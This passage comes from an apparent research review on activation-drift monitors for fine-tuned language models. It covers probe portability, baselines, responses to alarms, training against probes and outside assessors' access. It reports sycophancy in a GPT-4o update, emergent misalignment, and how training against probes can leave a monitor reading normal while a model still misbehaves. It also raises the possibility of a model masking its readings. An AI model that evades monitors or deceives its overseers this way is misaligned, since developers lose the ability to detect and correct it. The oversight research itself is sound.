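This repair suits a probe that classifies prompts, but it would disable a drift monitor, because the map is designed to make the new activations look like the old ones. If a developer fits the map by least squares with an offset, the mapped activations have exactly the same average as the old ones on the fitting prompts, so projection drift on those prompts is zero however much the model has changed. A developer who uses both should measure drift on the new model's unmapped activations.

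Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map. They choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describe every other prompt by how far its activation is from each anchor's:

angle to anchor a = arccos( h(x)·h(a) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a)‖) )

With 300 anchors, each prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's width. The best version joins the activations from many layers into one vector before computing the angles. A probe trained on these angles in one model can run on another model without labels from that model.

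Fine-tuning on refusals weakened ordinary frozen probes more than anchored probes in two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The probes had to separate unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes. The ordinary probes lost between 4.8 and 9.8 points of AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the anchored probes lost between 0.1 and 4.2.

The reason for the advantage is unclear, but much of it may come from combining layers. On the larger model, anchored probes that read a single layer lost up to 13 points and were no better than ordinary ones. The results above also used anchor activations saved from the old model, whereas the angles between prompts and anchors would stay the same under a rotation of all activations if the developer recomputed the anchors on the new model. Recomputing them gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm. For the 3-billion-parameter model after 512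 LoRA examples, it raised the loss from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

Probes transferred less reliably to an entirely different model. One set of probes predicted whether a separate safety classifier would label a model's answer unsafe. On a benchmark called BeaverTails, a probe trained on the model itself scored 94.9, and one transferred from another model scored 86.4. The transferred score fell to 63.0 on Gemma 3 12B and 57.5 on GPT-OSS-20B, two newer models from other developers, although these figures are noisy because the newer models gave few unsafe answers. Probes that predicted whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct failed more clearly. When transferred to GPT-OSS, they scored 52.4, barely above chance, even though the information was present in the model, since a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 78.7.

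Anchored probes have so far classified individual prompts and answers. To measure drift, they would need saved anchors. If the anchors were recomputed, a shift that moved them and the prompts together would largely cancel out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, a fault that this kind of monitor is meant to detect. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

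OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o after offline evaluations and a limited trial with users gave good results, according to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a forum summary of the company's account. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave their concerns too little weight. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on user feedback, and together these changes weakened the main reward signal.

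Before the release, OpenAI could have run a fixed set of prompts through the old and new versions and compared their average activations along a sycophancy direction. A large shift towards sycophancy would have supported the testers' impression and justified a targeted test. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for the update, and only OpenAI could make it, because GPT-4o's weights are not public.

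The reading might not have been decisive. Sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise appear to have separate directions, so a direction built from multiple-choice questions about agreement might have missed a model that encourages anger. OpenAI applied the reward through reinforcement learning, where trait monitors are untested. It would also have needed to know how far a normal update moves the reading. GPT-4o had received five major updates in ChatGPT since its launch (Willison, 2025). With only four or five earlier shifts, an alarm set at the largest of them would go off for a normal update about one time in five or six.

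Willison also quotes OpenAI as saying that its post-training starts from a pre-trained base model. If each update repeats that process, each release is trained from a base model rather than from the previous release. A monitor would then have to compare separately trained models, which may have larger harmless differences than a model and its fine-tuned copy.

### Frozen baseline, rolling baseline or both?

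A developer who updates a model repeatedly can measure each version's drift from a fixed reference model (a frozen baseline) or from the previous version (a rolling baseline). Each baseline detects harm that the other tends to miss.

Suppose each harmless update changes a reading by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rolling alarm goes off if the latest change exceeds 3. After n updates, the total change has a standard deviation of √n, so the frozen alarm goes off if the total exceeds 3√n. Each alarm then has about a 0.1% chance of going off falsely at any given update.

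| Harmful change | Chance that the rolling alarm detects it | Chance that the frozen alarm detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 25 updates adds 0.9 | 36% over all 25 updates | 93% at the 25th update |
| The 25th update alone adds 5 | 98% | 2% |

Slow harm accumulates in the frozen reading, but each step is too small to trigger the rolling alarm. A sudden change is easy to see when the model is compared with its previous version, but hard to distinguish from the variation that has built up since the reference model. A CUSUM on the rolling changes can detect some of the harm that falls between these two cases. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, it would detect the slow harm after about 12 updates on average, but it would mostly miss harm of less than 0.5 per update.

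Harmless drift also accumulates when measured from the frozen baseline. If each harmless update added 0.5 on average, the frozen alarm would have a 31% chance of a false alarm at the 25th update. The developer can subtract the expected harmless drift, but that estimate gets less reliable as updates accumulate.

Using both baselines is therefore the best default. One set of forward passes gives both readings, so the second baseline adds almost no computation, and it at most doubles the rate of chance false alarms. The frozen reference will need replacing from time to time. As the misaligned-start result shows, a version should become the new reference only after it has passed broad behavioural tests. Passing the monitor is not enough, because a slow change could have gone undetected. The developer should also keep the old reference model's weights, because the reference will have to be measured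 again if the prompts, directions or layer change.

A developer should keep using the old directions alongside newly extracted ones, since a gap between their readings can reveal a change that either would miss alone. Thresholds, however, should be reset with new labelled runs whenever the training method changes. After the move to full fine-tuning, the ranking stayed largely intact, but the old threshold missed a fifth of dangerous checkpoints. If the developer moves to a new base model with different activations, readings along the old directions cannot continue, and only behavioural tests can connect the old series to the new one.

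## Who should run the monitor, and what should follow an alarm?

The developer has to run the monitor, because doing so requires the model's activations at every checkpoint and outsiders rarely have them. An alarm should start an investigation rather than end the run, since most alarms may be false when harmful runs are rare. Before training starts, the developer should write down how it will respond to an alarm and who will decide, because a team with a deadline can easily find reasons to dismiss one.

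### From alarm to decision

The investigation should begin by repeating the measurement, which takes seconds, with a second set of neutral prompts run through both the starting model and the checkpoint. This shows whether the shift depends on the choice of prompts. Running the original prompts through the same checkpoint again would catch only software faults. Measuring movement along a few directions unrelated to safety helps show whether the whole activation space has moved.

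If the shift is real, the developer should test the model's behaviour with reasoning on and off, because reasoning can hide most of a change. The 72 answers used for routine tests are too few to clear a model, because even if none is misaligned, the true rate of misaligned answers could be as high as 4% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 answers with no misalignment.

The tests should also cover more than one kind of failure. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code, 15 combinations of model and seed got worse at either general alignment or truthfulness, but only five got worse at both.

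Suppose an alarm has raised the probability that a run is harmful from 1% to 17%, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that the behavioural tests catch 95% of harmful runs, wrongly fail 1% of harmless ones, and make mistakes unrelated to the monitor's. A failed test then raises the probability to 95%, and a pass lowers it back to 1%, the probability for an average run.

The developer should inspect the training data even after a pass. The change-point estimate suggests where to start. With 16 examples per step and a checkpoint every 10 steps, the model trains on 160 examples between checkpoints, few enough for a person to read. The estimate helps less if harmful examples are spread evenly through the data, because every interval then looks alike. More precise tools can trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. In September 2026, Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, described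 how the interpretability company Goodfire had done this and tested targeted fixes.

The table gives a reasonable decision for each outcome.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both tests pass and the data look sound | Continue, and keep the run as an example of benign drift |
| Both tests pass, but the data contain harmful examples | Return to the checkpoint before those examples, remove them and resume |
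| The model fails only with reasoning off | Roll back, unless everyone will use the model with reasoning on |
| The model fails with reasoning on | Return to the last checkpoint that passes, and correct the data before resuming |
| No checkpoint passes, or the failure returns after the correction | Stop |

Retraining with new seeds until the alarm stays silent is unsafe. If the monitor has a 5% chance of missing a harmful run, it has about a 40% chance of missing at least one in ten independent harmful runs.

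OpenAI took similar steps in 2026, although in response to observed behaviour instead of an internal reading. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

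### What early stopping loses

Rolling back is easier to accept if the model has already learned most of its task. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which a model trained on insecure code was not significantly less aligned than one trained on secure code. In the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by that checkpoint. Five had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%.

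The last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40. In Qwen3-235B, changing only the seed moved it from step 24 to step 12. A developer therefore can't choose a safe stopping point in advance and needs measurements during the run. Schreiber and Goldstein used behavioural tests for these measurements and left combining early stopping with internal monitoring to future work. An alarm that comes one checkpoint late would still be useful if the developer has kept the earlier checkpoints.

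The 93% figure does not apply to every kind of training. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. No model could keep 90% of the task and stay aligned. The task was harmful in both experiments, so the results don't show how much useful learning a developer would lose if a few bad examples had contaminated a good dataset.

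An earlier checkpoint may also be less sound than it looks. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than the version trained on secure code. A checkpoint should therefore have to pass a test that includes adversarial prompts before training resumes from it.

A partial rollback might preserve more of the model's performance on the task. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) restores some of the original weights, chosen to realign the fine-tuned model's harmfulness direction with the original model's. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach et al., 2026) instead adjusts the fine-tuned model to make harmful outputs less likely while preserving its task performance. The first method would make the harmfulness direction look normal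 by design, so confirming that the repair had worked would require other evidence.

### Using the signal to correct training

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a developer could use the monitored direction to stop the drift. Du and colleagues do this for refusal by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction loss + α × sum of |r·xₜ − r·x₀|

Here r is a layer's refusal direction before training, and x₀ and xₜ are the activations for the same answer token at the start and at step t. The sum covers all layers and answer tokens. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the penalty usually made the model safer without hurting performance on the task. Raising α to 1 or 2 made the model safer still, but it learned the task less well.

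An improved version applies a strong penalty at first to counter the sharp early drift, then returns to ordinary fine-tuning. It also adds 1,000 safety examples. Because these can improve safety by themselves, the simpler version is better evidence that the penalty works.

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) suggests why a strong penalty hurts learning. In five Llama and Qwen models, the subspaces that amplified safe behaviour also amplified useful behaviour. The paper concludes that subspace-based defences have fundamental limits.

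*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) uses a direction defined by the model's training history. Its hypothesis is that further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, tends to pull a model back towards the behaviour it learned in its large early training phases. The cosine between the model's drift and this "reversion direction" was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20, when about 42% of the drift's squared length lay along that direction.

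Blocking movement along the reversion direction lowered harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss of task performance. This suggests that the movement helps cause the loss of safety, although the paper does not claim to have found a unique safety direction. At step 100, the cosine was −0.21 with blocking and 0.65 without it. Removing the movement exactly would have given zero, so blocking seems to have pushed the model slightly in the opposite direction, which may explain part of the improvement.

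The drift was also more closely aligned with the reversion direction than 99% of random directions would be, but this is an easy test to pass. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of only about 0.04 is enough, and fine-tuning doesn't move models in random directions.

### Does correction spoil the measurement?

Training against a measured direction may make the measurement uninformative. Suppose a model misbehaves when the sum of two coordinates exceeds 1, and fine-tuning would raise each of them to 0.6. A penalty can hold the first coordinate at zero, but training can still raise the second to 1.2. A monitor of the first coordinate then shows no drift, but the model still misbehaves. In a 2025 essay, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

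In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found 20 sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B that could induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the model on narrow harmful datasets, adding a penalty when these features moved in the harmful direction. After one epoch, emergent misalignment was 93% lower on average across six datasets. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4%.

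With more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered whether later layers had learned to work around the penalty, but misalignment also returned when they froze those layers. The misalignment disappeared when they replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's as the model generated each token. The harmful signal was therefore present at that layer, probably in features outside the chosen 20. A new search found more features that could steer the model towards misalignment, and penalising these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower.

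A monitor limited to the original 20 features could therefore have missed the returning misalignment, but a new search of the activations could still find signs of it.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested whether updating the measurement solves the problem. The researchers trained two models that readily complied with harmful requests, using probes for harmful content as the only safety signal. A second loss term kept the models close to their original behaviour on ordinary prompts.

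With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer. The same method raised a Qwen model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models. The new probes detected harmful content with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, their AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. In this experiment, training against probes did not remove the information that a later audit would need.

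A good AUROC can't show whether the training worked, because new probes were also able to detect harmful content in the models that were trained against frozen probes and still behaved badly.

Training against harmfulness probes also garbled many of the models' answers to harmful requests, which they rarely refused outright. One model treated a request for bomb-making instructions as a request for a "bomb dish" and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Answers remained coherent after the honesty training.

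Updating a drift monitor's probe solves only part of the problem, because readings along the new direction can't be compared with earlier ones. A developer who wants both correction and oversight should keep some directions out of training and use them only for monitoring. These should overlap as little as possible with the penalised directions, since a penalty on one direction also limits movement along nearby ones. The final judgement should still rest on behavioural tests. A capable model might also learn to keep its readings normal while misbehaving, so no internal measurement should be the only safeguard.

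### What outsiders can see

When a company fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's service, usually only the provider can monitor the model's activations. Schreiber and Goldstein note that OpenAI's service doesn't give customers access to checkpoints, and they call on providers to offer this access along with tools for monitoring alignment. Meanwhile, customers can try a lower learning rate. With GPT-4o, lowering it to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

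Outside assessors also depend on the developer, and many have had access only to finished or nearly finished models. SecureBio (2026) had two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), including their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning text. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses failures that arise earlier in development.

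OpenAI has since agreed to let some assessors work inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table summarises their roles, based on OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access described |
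|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Outputs sampled from checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records |
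| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning text, selected tests and transcripts |

Of the four roles, Goodfire's is the closest to drift monitoring, and only its description mentions analysing model internals. METR will sample outputs from a checkpoint, which is enough for behavioural tests but not for measuring activations. Apollo Research will have checkpoints and tools for independent testing, but the terms don't specify whether this includes access to activations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

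Goodfire may also be the least independent of the four. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had considered buying the company. By contrast, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, but its terms don't mention activations.

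NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say the programme falls far short of what the company promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable.

Restrictions on publication matter too, because an alarm during training concerns a model that the developer hasn't yet released. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings.

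Drift monitoring could work with narrower access than these agreements provide. An assessor could write the neutral prompts and set the threshold, and the developer could run the prompts at each checkpoint and share only the seven trait readings. A run with 13 checkpoints would produce 91 numbers, which reveal little about how the model works. To discourage false reports, the developer could record a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint during training, and the assessor could later recompute a few readings on the developer's premises. The assessor would still need the developer's help with calibration, which requires deliberately misaligned copies of the model.
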